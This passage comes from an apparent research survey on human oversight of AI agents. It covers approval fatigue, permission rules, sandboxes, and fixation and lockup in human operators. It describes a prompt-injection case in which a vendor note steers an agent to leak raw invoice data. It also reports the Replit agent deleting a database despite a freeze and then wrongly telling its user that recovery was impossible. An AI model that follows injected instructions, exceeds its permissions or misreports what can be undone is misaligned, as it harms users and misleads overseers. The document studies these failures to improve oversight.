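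This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 93% figure, though it probably overstates the problem. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had answered 50 prompts. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated check the default.

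### Permissions written in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they might do better to decide once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

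One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after an AI model had approved the other eight, which were harmless. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
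|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved or refused each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

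The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left those decisions to prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any of the tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, since they couldn't know when they wrote the rule that no task would require the information.

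The approval rates in the last row of the table, 66.8% for people who wrote rules and 40.3% for people who decided on each action, cover different sets of decisions, so the gap doesn't show that writing rules makes people approve more overreach. People who decided on each action judged all seven cases of overreach, while people who wrote rules judged only the cases they had assigned to "ask". Ten of the rule writers, for example, had chosen "never" for private information. They would probably have refused those requests at a prompt too, but the 66.8% doesn't count those refusals, which makes the group look more permissive.

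However, this selection can't explain the whole gap. The group's rules settled 46 of its 245 overreaching actions without a prompt. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. The rules condition may well have made people more permissive, but the experiment can't show why. The conditions also differed in the timing and number of prompts, and Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules condition alone. The result for blocked overreach was similar when those participants were excluded.

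Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the rules group, all 31 people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. But when participants in that group were prompted about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved 24 of 56. Participants in all three groups rated their control highly, so feeling in control didn't prevent these approvals.

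### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An overseer who reads each prompt carefully can still miss harm that lies in the sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and then send an outside auditor only the totals. Suppose the agent requests approval for four steps.

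| Request | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|
| Read the supplier invoices | The task requires it |
| Read a note from a vendor | It may explain a discrepancy |
| Create a file called report.csv | It overwrites nothing and can be deleted |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | The user named the auditor as the recipient |

Instructions planted in the vendor's note, an attack known as prompt injection, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The last step then sends the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold. To refuse it, the overseer has to remember the restriction, find out what the file contains and see that they conflict, because the final approval prompt shows only a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

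Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. For the invoices, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor, but it left the reviewer to judge whether this broke the user's restriction.

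| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals were about eight points lower still when that information was organised around the consequence, but the 95% interval ran from about 20 points lower to 4 points higher, so it is unclear whether the organisation reduced them. With this layout, reviewers decided about five seconds faster than with the log. They also answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly, though that difference could be chance.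 Both detailed interfaces were much more demanding to use than the short description.

The consequence statement made no difference in the cases where reviewers most needed help, those in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the statement, though with only 30 decisions per interface, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that reviewers may need to see each step.

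In real use, far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe, which changes the balance of benefits and drawbacks. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in the study. Showing them the combined consequence instead of the short description would prevent about three more unsafe actions, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and take nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments but too much trouble for file edits. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also grow less suspicious, which would reduce both the number of additional unsafe actions prevented and the number of additional legitimate requests refused.

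The statements in the study were always correct, but in practice software would have to produce them. When the researchers tested that software, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. An overseer who relies on the statements has little chance of catching the other 13.

### Fewer prompts, sandboxes and whole plans

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to show fewer prompts. Users already do this, often by granting very broad permissions. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule so broad that it effectively allowed any command. Narrower permissions may help. Li and colleagues built a system that offers lasting permissions limited to, for example, one folder or one recipient. In their test with 16 people, participants chose these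 permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "always allow" for a whole tool under the usual prompts. This should reduce later prompts while still requiring approval for new folders and recipients.

An automated reviewer can also remove most prompts, but then nobody sees the actions it wrongly approves. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by taking a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic says that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with the check. Fewer prompts don't guarantee better judgement either. In Yan's experiment, the automated-review group saw only ten prompts, seven of which concerned overreach, and still approved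 almost half of that overreach.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whatever anyone approves. In OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. If the online shop's agent worked in a sandbox containing a copy of the database, it could delete any number of rows without losing a real order.

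However, useful work often requires something outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and users turned them off because of repeated requests to leave the sandbox. Others left valuable files exposed because the files were inside them. The shop's agent would eventually have to change the live database to fix the duplicates, and the engineer would still need to approve the deletion then.

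Approving a whole plan gives the overseer context that single prompts lack. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, although many rejections may concern the approach rather than safety. If a plan for the invoices included "copy the invoice rows into the report", the overseer would see the problem before any data moved.

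But an agent writes its plan before it knows what it will find. The planted note changes the agent's behaviour only when the agent reads it, after the user has approved the plan. "Remove duplicate orders" is a sensible step in the shop's plan, but the engineer can't tell whether the agent has identified the right rows until it has selected them. Plan approval therefore works best when the agent must also ask before any irreversible step and get new approval if the plan changes.

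Zhong and colleagues propose that users approve file changes at the end of the agent's work. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, and separately asks before the agent reads sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the usual set-up and matched its success rate. However, it can't hold back an email or a change to a remote database, and the final review may be long. The user would also be checking finished work, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss silent defects in such work.

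## Holding on to a wrong explanation

An overseer who notices a strange command, or refuses one, still has to work out what is happening. The engineer at the online shop might see that the agent has selected 4,000 orders for deletion and conclude that the checkout fault produced 4,000 duplicates. A first explanation is usually a guess, because the overseer often has to act before all the evidence is in. A wrong guess does little harm if the overseer soon drops it. In a fixation error, the overseer keeps the wrong explanation even after evidence against it appears.

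*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) sets conditions for calling someone fixated. The person must persist in a judgement or course of action for some time, cues that could have led to a revision must have been within reach, and the circumstances of the problem must have pushed the person towards one reading of it. An engineer who doesn't know enough to find the fault is not fixated under this definition. Fixation can affect experienced people, whose first assessment is normally sensible given what they knew at the time.

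### Three patterns of fixation

Woods and colleagues describe three patterns from a 1990 chapter by De Keyser and Woods. An invented example from the online shop can illustrate each one.

In "this and nothing else", people stick to one explanation despite all the evidence against it, and often repeat the same action without result. Suppose the engineer decides that customers are double-clicking the payment button. The agent disables the button for two seconds after each click, but the double charges continue, so the engineer asks for five seconds, and then for ten. Many of the affected customers never touch the button, because their subscriptions renew automatically.

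In "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. Suppose orders keep disappearing after an engineer closes the agent's window. The engineer suspects a colleague, then a nightly clean-up job, then a faulty backup, but never considers that the agent started a background process that is still running.

In "everything is O.K.", people explain away the signs that something is wrong. Suppose the agent has found 4,000 duplicates, but only 60 customers have complained about double charges. The engineer reasons that most customers don't read their bank statements, which is probably true, and sees no reason to look further.

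Some problems encourage fixation more than others. In a "garden-path" problem, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer before weaker cues point to the right one. Woods and colleagues stress that people can go wrong on such problems without lacking knowledge, because they apply a way of reasoning that usually works to a problem it doesn't suit.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was losing cooling water, but its operators believed it had too much. They believed this for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

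| Time since the start | What was happening | What the operators could see | What they believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 seconds | The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open | The light for the valve went out | They believed the valve had closed |
| 2 minutes | Pressure fell, and emergency pumps automatically began adding water | The water level in the pressuriser was rising | They believed there was too much water |
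| About 4½ minutes | Water was escaping through the open valve | The level was high and the pressure low | They cut the emergency flow sharply |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The main circulation pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water | The pumps were shaking | They switched the pumps off to protect them |
| 142 minutes | The core had lost much of its water | The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot | They closed a second valve, which stopped the leak |

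The operators relied on two instruments that were working properly but did not measure what they needed to know. The first was a light for the valve, which went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open stopped, whether or not the valve had actually closed. The second showed the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds part water and part steam. No instrument measured the water around the core directly, so the operators judged it from this level. That usually works, but as pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level rose while the total amount of water shrank.

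The operators believed the system contained too much water, and if it had, cutting the emergency flow would have been right. They had learned in training to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure.

Evidence against the operators' explanation appeared early. Low pressure didn't fit a system that was too full. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hotter than it should have been with the valve shut, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the operators were used to high readings. More than a hundred alarms also went off in the first few minutes, and most didn't help them tell one explanation from another.

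The staff revised their explanation at 6:22 a.m., after a shift supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the relief valve. Newcomers often break a fixation in this way. But the staff had only partly corrected their understanding. When hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the reactor building that afternoon and a recorder registered a jump in pressure, people in the control room blamed a faulty instrument.

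Another crew had already made the same mistake. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the accident, describes an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. The same type of valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water, apparently because they trusted the level. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so no serious harm followed. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but the Commission found that they disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. (The industry rewrote its emergency procedures after the 1979 accident.)

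The operators at Three Mile Island had far more time to act than most people who supervise an AI agent. They had well over an hour, compared with nine seconds in the PocketOS deletion, but they held to a wrong explanation throughout. Extra time helps overseers much less once they have stopped looking for the cause.

### Why more open-mindedness isn't always better

An experiment with anaesthetists suggests that considering more explanations, the obvious remedy for fixation, can also fail. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports how 39 doctors in advanced anaesthesia training handled an emergency in a simulated operating theatre, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Rudolph had collected the data for an earlier dissertation.

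Each doctor took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could also have explained this, but the scenario contained evidence against each. Treating the wrong cause brought no lasting improvement, and without the right treatment her heart could stop.

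Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups from what they said and did.

| Pattern | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

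*(The middle three columns are averages per doctor.)*

The stalled doctors could hardly form a diagnosis and so did almost nothing. The fixated doctors quickly settled on a plausible diagnosis and kept coming back to it, often repeating the same treatment. The "vagabonds" moved from one plausible diagnosis to the next without testing any properly. They were the largest group and considered the most diagnoses, but none of these doctors solved the problem.

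The adaptive doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses than the vagabonds but took more than twice as many steps to treat and test each one. In this setting a treatment is also a test, because if a drug that relaxes the airways changes nothing, asthma becomes less likely. A doctor who gives up on asthma before trying the drug hasn't learned whether the patient has it, and may well come back to it soon after.

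Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model of this process. Each simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis, whose plausibility starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the doctor takes steps to treat it, evidence accumulates and the plausibility rises or falls. Meanwhile a rival diagnosis becomes more plausible, and if it overtakes the leading one, the doctor switches to it and starts again. They also assumed that the more plausible the leading diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, and one setting controls how strong this effect is. In the main runs, every doctor considers the same series of diagnoses, and only the fourth is right.

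When the effect is strong, the doctor never abandons the first diagnosis. When it is weak, the doctor quickly rejects the first three diagnoses, which are wrong, but also rejects the correct fourth one because another diagnosis overtakes it before the tests can confirm it. When it is moderate, the doctor drops the three wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one. Some stubbornness is therefore useful when evidence takes time to arrive. Faster testing can make up for too little stubbornness, but it has to be faster still when new diagnoses come to mind more quickly.

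The model can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers built it to reproduce the four patterns, and they acknowledge that other settings would produce some of them too. For example, a doctor might get stuck because no alternatives come to mind. Still, simply telling people to keep an open mind may be risky. Based on the model, Morrison and colleagues suggest that training people to avoid fixation could turn more of them into vagabonds.

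This may apply to people who supervise AI agents. An engineer who asks an agent what else could be causing the double charges can get ten plausible causes in a few seconds. In the anaesthesia model, getting alternatives this quickly makes vagabonding more likely unless testing speeds up as well. Testing an explanation in software is often quick, though. Checking whether the affected customers have subscriptions takes one database query and puts nobody at risk, provided the engineer has paused the agent first.

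### When the agent supplies the explanation

Unlike a doctor, who has to come up with a diagnosis, an engineer can get one from the agent that caused the problem. For example, an engineer asks why an agent wants to delete 4,000 orders, and the agent replies that the checkout page recorded each of them twice. The reply is clear, fits the task and arrives before the engineer has looked at any of the orders. If it is wrong, it is the kind of strong early cue that starts a garden-path problem.

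Much simpler machines have misled experts in this way. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a doctor used an electronic controller to drip a powerful drug that lowers blood pressure. The controller sounded an alarm because no drug was flowing, and the doctor found a closed valve in the tube and opened it. The drug then poured through in a continuous stream, but the controller detected flow by counting drops, so it gave the same alarm. The patient's blood pressure was falling by then, and the doctor switched the controller off, which did not stop the drug. As far as the doctors knew, the device was off and could not be the cause.

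The clinicians looked for other causes while the patient's blood pressure fell from above 160 to below 60. They gave drugs to raise it without waiting for a diagnosis, so the patient came to no lasting harm. Pausing an agent before investigating similarly gives overseers time to find the cause.

The controller could give only a fixed message, but an AI agent can answer follow-up questions, which should help when its explanation is right. When the explanation is wrong, the agent may reinterpret each new piece of evidence to fit it. If the engineer asks why only 60 customers have complained, the agent may reply that most people don't check their statements. A fixated doctor has to explain away the evidence unaided, but an agent can fluently do much of this for the engineer.

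Agents' explanations are also likely to be least reliable when something has gone wrong, because whatever misled the agent about the task can mislead it about its own actions. An agent that has mistaken repeat customers for duplicates will probably call them duplicates when the engineer asks.

How much an explanation should change the engineer's mind depends on whether the agent would have given the same one if it were mistaken. Suppose the engineer is 70% sure that the rows are duplicates. Suppose also that the agent would call them duplicates in 95% of cases where they are, and in 80% of cases where they are not. After the agent's answer, the engineer's confidence should be

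*(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 73%*

The agent's answer should shift the engineer's confidence by only about three percentage points, however convincing it sounds. Suppose that real duplicates come from the same shopping basket 95% of the time, and repeat purchases only 5% of the time. If the engineer compares a pair of orders directly and finds that they came from different baskets, confidence should drop from 70% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but an overseer can usually learn more from evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong than from asking the agent again.

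There is little direct evidence on whether agents' explanations help or mislead people who are diagnosing a failure. Some participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues misread revealing evidence, but the experiment did not vary what the agent told them. The closest evidence that a wrong explanation can spread is that Anthropic's automated monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation. People may be more or less sceptical than that monitor.

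A direct test would give all overseers the same failure and logs, but give one group a correct explanation from the agent, another a wrong one and a third none. Researchers could then measure how long each group took to find the real cause and how many people never found it. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that agents' explanations cause fixation remains a prediction from older work.

### What the Replit agent said about recovery

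In July 2025, an AI agent was right about what it had done but wrong about what its user could still do. The agent, made by the company Replit, builds and runs applications from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been using it for nine days to build an application around a database of business executives. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the database anyway, and Wang and colleagues point out that Lemkin learned of this only afterward.

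When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation. Fortune (2025) reports that it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and claimed to have destroyed months of work in seconds. It also told him the data could not be recovered. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback (returning the system to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

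Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback himself, against the agent's advice. A news article excerpted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. In both accounts the data was recoverable, contrary to the agent's claim.

The agent correctly said that it had deleted the data without permission, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a reply that LatestLY reprinted. The agent was wrong about recovery. It explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. Lemkin could in principle check whether the queries had come back empty, but he had no way to check whether anything like panic had occurred, and the word would not have helped him prevent a repeat.

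A dramatic confession may make the rest of an account easier to believe, because people tend to trust someone who admits a serious mistake. At least one news outlet, Analytics India Magazine, reported as fact that "there was no way to reverse the operation" and treated the agent's own logs as confirmation. But those logs recorded what the agent had concluded, and only trying the rollback could show whether it worked.

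Lemkin could have found some reason for doubt in a description of the rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes". However, the description refers to the user's development environment, which is used for building and testing, and the agent had deleted live data. A user could reasonably have read the description and still been unsure.

Lemkin wasn't fixated for long, if at all, since he found out within about a day that the agent's claim was wrong. A user who had believed it might have given up on the data and started to rebuild it by hand. The wrong explanation would then have caused harm during recovery, when it was too late to prevent the deletion. This one incident can't show how often agents misjudge whether an action is reversible. The agent may have lacked accurate information about Replit's own features, which would be a fairly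 common kind of mistake.

### Is fixation only visible in hindsight?

Anyone who knows that the valve at Three Mile Island was open can easily see which readings should have revealed it. The operators had to pick those readings out from more than a hundred alarms, many of which deserved to be ignored. Woods and colleagues themselves warn that once someone has pointed out the right diagnosis, it seems obvious even to the person who missed it. Ignoring evidence that doesn't fit is also often correct, because some of it comes from false alarms. If the old leak really had made the pipe hot, nobody would now call the operators fixated for dismissing the high temperature.

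The label "operator error" can also be mistaken for an explanation when it only describes what happened. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on in its early stages. But it held that blaming operator error did not address the fundamental causes, and it examined what had confused the operators. The Davis-Besse incident supports this view, because a crew at a different plant responded to the same misleading readings with the same mistake. The readings and the training therefore probably explain more than the character of either crew.

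Simulator studies answer part of this objection. In the anaesthesia study, the researchers chose the fault beforehand and built in evidence against every other diagnosis, so nobody had to decide afterwards which cues had mattered. All 39 doctors faced the same problem, and seven solved it, so the information available was enough for people with similar training. *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) also defines fixation in general terms, as sticking to a single presumed diagnosis despite mounting cues that it is wrong. This definition doesn't depend on how the patient fares.

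But Rudolph drew the four groups from the same recordings they were then used to describe. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007) call the sorting inductive in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, and Rudolph developed the groups in the last part of the dissertation, after an earlier test had led to a revision of the theory. Knowing how a case ended may have influenced where Rudolph placed a doctor. Success was evidently not the only criterion, because two of the nine adaptive doctors failed to solve the problem. But exactly nine doctors reached the correct diagnosis. If these were the nine in the adaptive group, "adaptive" may partly mean "got it right", and the finding that only adaptive doctors succeeded would be less impressive than it looks.

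A stricter study would set the threshold before anyone took part. This should be fairly easy with AI agents, because software can record when each piece of evidence appeared on screen and what the overseer did next. For example, researchers could plant a wrong explanation in an agent's report and, two minutes later, show a query result that contradicts it. They would count overseers as fixated if they opened that result and then took two more actions that make sense only if the explanation is true. Researchers could also include runs in which the explanation is right and the contradictory result is a glitch, to detect the opposite mistake of abandoning a correct explanation.

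## Staying with one problem while another grows

An overseer can have a reasonable explanation for one problem and still fail because a worse one is developing elsewhere. On December 29, 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was about to land at Miami when the green light used to confirm that the nose wheel was locked down did not come on. The crew suspected that the light was faulty but couldn't be sure. They broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and headed west over the Everglades while they worked on the problem.

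The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash that followed. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) gives this sequence of events.

| Time before impact | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | It dipped by about 100 feet | They corrected the dip, and the captain sent the flight engineer below to look at the wheel |
| 2 min 40 s | Engine power began to fall, and a descent followed | The captain and first officer were dealing with the light's jammed cover |
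| 1 min 34 s | It was 250 feet too low, and a half-second chord sounded | Nobody mentioned the chord |
| 32 s | It had sunk to about 900 feet | An air traffic controller asked how things were "comin' along", and they asked to turn back |
| 7 s | It was turning and still descending | The first officer said, "We did something to the altitude" |

The nose wheel was locked in the down position, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out. The autopilot had stopped holding the altitude, possibly because the captain nudged the control column while turning to speak to the flight engineer. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died, including two who died later from their injuries.

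Psychologists use this crash as the standard example of cognitive lockup, the tendency to keep working on one problem while neglecting a more urgent one. It differs from a fixation error, which is holding on to a wrong explanation of a problem despite the evidence. Suppose the engineer at the online shop also has a second agent, which sends refunds. The engineer makes a fixation error by still blaming double-clicking for the double charges after the evidence has ruled it out. Lockup can occur even after the engineer finds the real cause, if they keep tidying up the fix while the second agent refunds the wrong customers. Fixation can lead to lockup because a wrong explanation usually makes a problem take longer.

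A problem can go unattended because nobody has noticed it, or because someone has noticed it and put it off. The crew of flight 401 had very little warning of their problem. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the chord was the only altitude alert they got, because on Eastern's aircraft the amber light that went with it did not flash below 2,500 feet. Nothing on the cockpit recording indicates that they heard the chord, and the controller's question did not mention altitude. Yet people often describe the crew as if they had put the problem off. For example, Schreuder and Mioch (2011) write in *The effect of time pressure and task completion* that the pilot ignored multiple warnings. The crash shows how serious the consequences of lockup can be, but it does little to explain why people would leave an urgent problem they know about.

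### Experiments with a second fault

Moray and Rotenberg (1989) defined cognitive lockup as a tendency to deal with disturbances one after another, and demonstrated it in *Fault management in process control*. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010) describe the experiment in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*. Participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems. In one scenario, a single subsystem developed a fault, and in another, a second subsystem failed before participants could have finished dealing with the first. Moray and Rotenberg studied participants' eye movements and actions, and found that they turned to the second fault much later than they had turned to the first.

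A delay like this isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who is already busy will reach a new fault later than someone who is free, and finishing the current repair first may be sensible if the new fault can wait.

An experiment by Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996) is harder to explain this way. Participants also supervised four subsystems, but when a further fault occurred, they could stabilise the affected subsystem, which should have kept the second fault from getting worse while they finished the first repair. Most participants didn't use this option and handled the faults in order. Stabilising a subsystem is much like pausing an AI agent. An engineer with two misbehaving agents can pause one in a few seconds and go back to the other, but this result suggests that many people wouldn't think of pausing or wouldn't see the need.

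Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) suggested that automation itself contributes to lockup. Operators who are less aware of what an automated plant is doing may not understand how its subsystems affect one another, and so may not see why a fault in one matters. If so, people who know the underlying system well should be less prone to lockup, but an engineer who has let agents write most of the code may not know it well.

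### Four explanations for lockup

Researchers have offered four explanations for why people stay with one problem while another grows. People may have poor awareness, lack the mental capacity to take on a second problem, find switching too demanding, or make a biased decision to stay. Meij set out to test these explanations in *Sticking to plans* (2004), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Participants fought fires on a simulated ship. They had to spot each fire, work out how urgent it was and how to treat it, and put it out. Two fires could burn at once, so participants sometimes had to choose between them.

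Meij's participants noticed the second fire but left it burning until they had put out the first, so poor awareness did not explain their behavior. The crew of flight 401, by contrast, reacted as soon as they noticed their altitude. A louder alarm might have saved the aircraft, but it would probably have made little difference to Meij's participants.

Moray and Rotenberg attributed lockup to limited capacity. If they were right, a harder first problem should cause more lockup, because it leaves less capacity for anything else. Meij made the fires harder to diagnose, but lockup did not increase. Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) also found evidence against this explanation, in a study of people handling emergencies on a ship. When overloaded, these people switched between tasks far more often than was ideal, and the researchers found no lockup.

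Switching tasks does make people slower and less accurate than repeating one. Meij's participants showed considerably less lockup when the benefit of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks. But the drawbacks had to be disproportionately small before participants would leave a fire, and some lockup remained even then.

Meij therefore concluded that people are biased towards staying, and examined whether the bias might come from how much they had already invested in a task or how close they were to finishing it. Among people who had invested a lot, those who were nearly done tended to stay, while those who still had far to go tended to leave. This counts against the explanation that people stay to avoid wasting the effort they have already made, because that should have kept both groups at their task.

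Mioch and colleagues built switching costs into a computer model of a pilot. Each of the simulated pilot's goals has a priority, which rises the longer the goal waits. The pilot switches to another goal only if

*priority of the other goal > priority of the current goal + switching cost*

When the switching cost is high, the pilot keeps working on the current goal even if another is clearly more important. This is called lockup. The model assumes that the switching cost rises when tasks take up more than about 75% of the available time. A later experiment, which one of the model's developers helped run, did not support this assumption, though it seems plausible.

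### Nearly finished tasks and time pressure

People who have nearly finished a task have often nearly run out of time too, so it can be hard to tell which of the two keeps them on the task. Schreuder and Mioch separated these factors in an experiment with 46 people, using a version of Meij's task. Participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions to find the right way to treat a fire, and each answer about an ordinary fire took four seconds to arrive. In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out after they had asked either one question or three.

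Participants gained three points for putting out an urgent fire and lost three if it burned down. An ordinary fire was worth one point either way. The researchers set the timing so that anyone who finished the ordinary fire first would always lose the urgent one.

| | Urgent fire after one question | Urgent fire after three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which participants finished the ordinary fire first | 11% | 43% |
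| Average time to switch to the urgent fire | 4.1 s | 5.9 s |

By comparison, participants took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the first fire in a scenario, when they had nothing else to do.

Time pressure made no detectable difference to lockup. Participants showed about as much of it when they had 20 or 25 seconds for the ordinary fire, which was barely enough, as when they had 55. However, these deadlines were fixed, and a situation that keeps getting worse may affect people differently.

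Lockup fell with practice, from 34% of scenarios the first time participants met a combination of conditions to 21% the second time. Participants were still more likely to stay with a nearly finished fire, even after seeing an urgent one burn down.

Some of those who stayed may have been taking a reasonable gamble, because they could see how long the ordinary fire would last but not how long they had for the urgent one. When time was short and the first fire was nearly out, switching meant losing that fire, for a score of 3 − 1 = 2. Staying would bring 4 points if they could still save the urgent fire afterwards, and 1 − 3 = −2 if they couldn't. If *p* is their estimate of the chance of saving it, staying is the better bet when

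*4p − 2(1 − p) > 2*, which means *p* > 2/3

With only one question left to ask, a confident participant might well have put the chance above two thirds.

This can't explain why participants stayed about as often when they had 55 seconds, which was enough time to deal with the urgent fire, return to the ordinary one and collect all four points. Staying could never earn more than that. A real bias therefore seems likely, at least among young and mostly well-educated people playing a game for a €20 prize. It is less certain that nearness to completion caused it, because participants who had asked three questions had also invested more than those who had asked one. Investment is the less likely cause, because Meij found that people tend to abandon a task when they have invested a lot and still have far to go.

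### Differences between people

Some people are also slower than others to respond to a second problem. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, asked 85 participants to monitor automated aircraft functions and tested their working memory and sustained attention. According to a press release about the study, *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), the participants were students aged 18 to 39 who watched displays similar to those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then an engine.

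Participants responded more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention responded faster to both, and their advantage was larger for the second. This makes the capacity explanation plausible again, though Meij's results had seemed to rule it out. Bias and capacity could both play a role if bias affects whether people decide to switch and capacity affects how quickly they do so. But if the autopilot always failed first, part of the delay may simply be the time people take to recognise an engine failure.

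### When finishing first is the right choice

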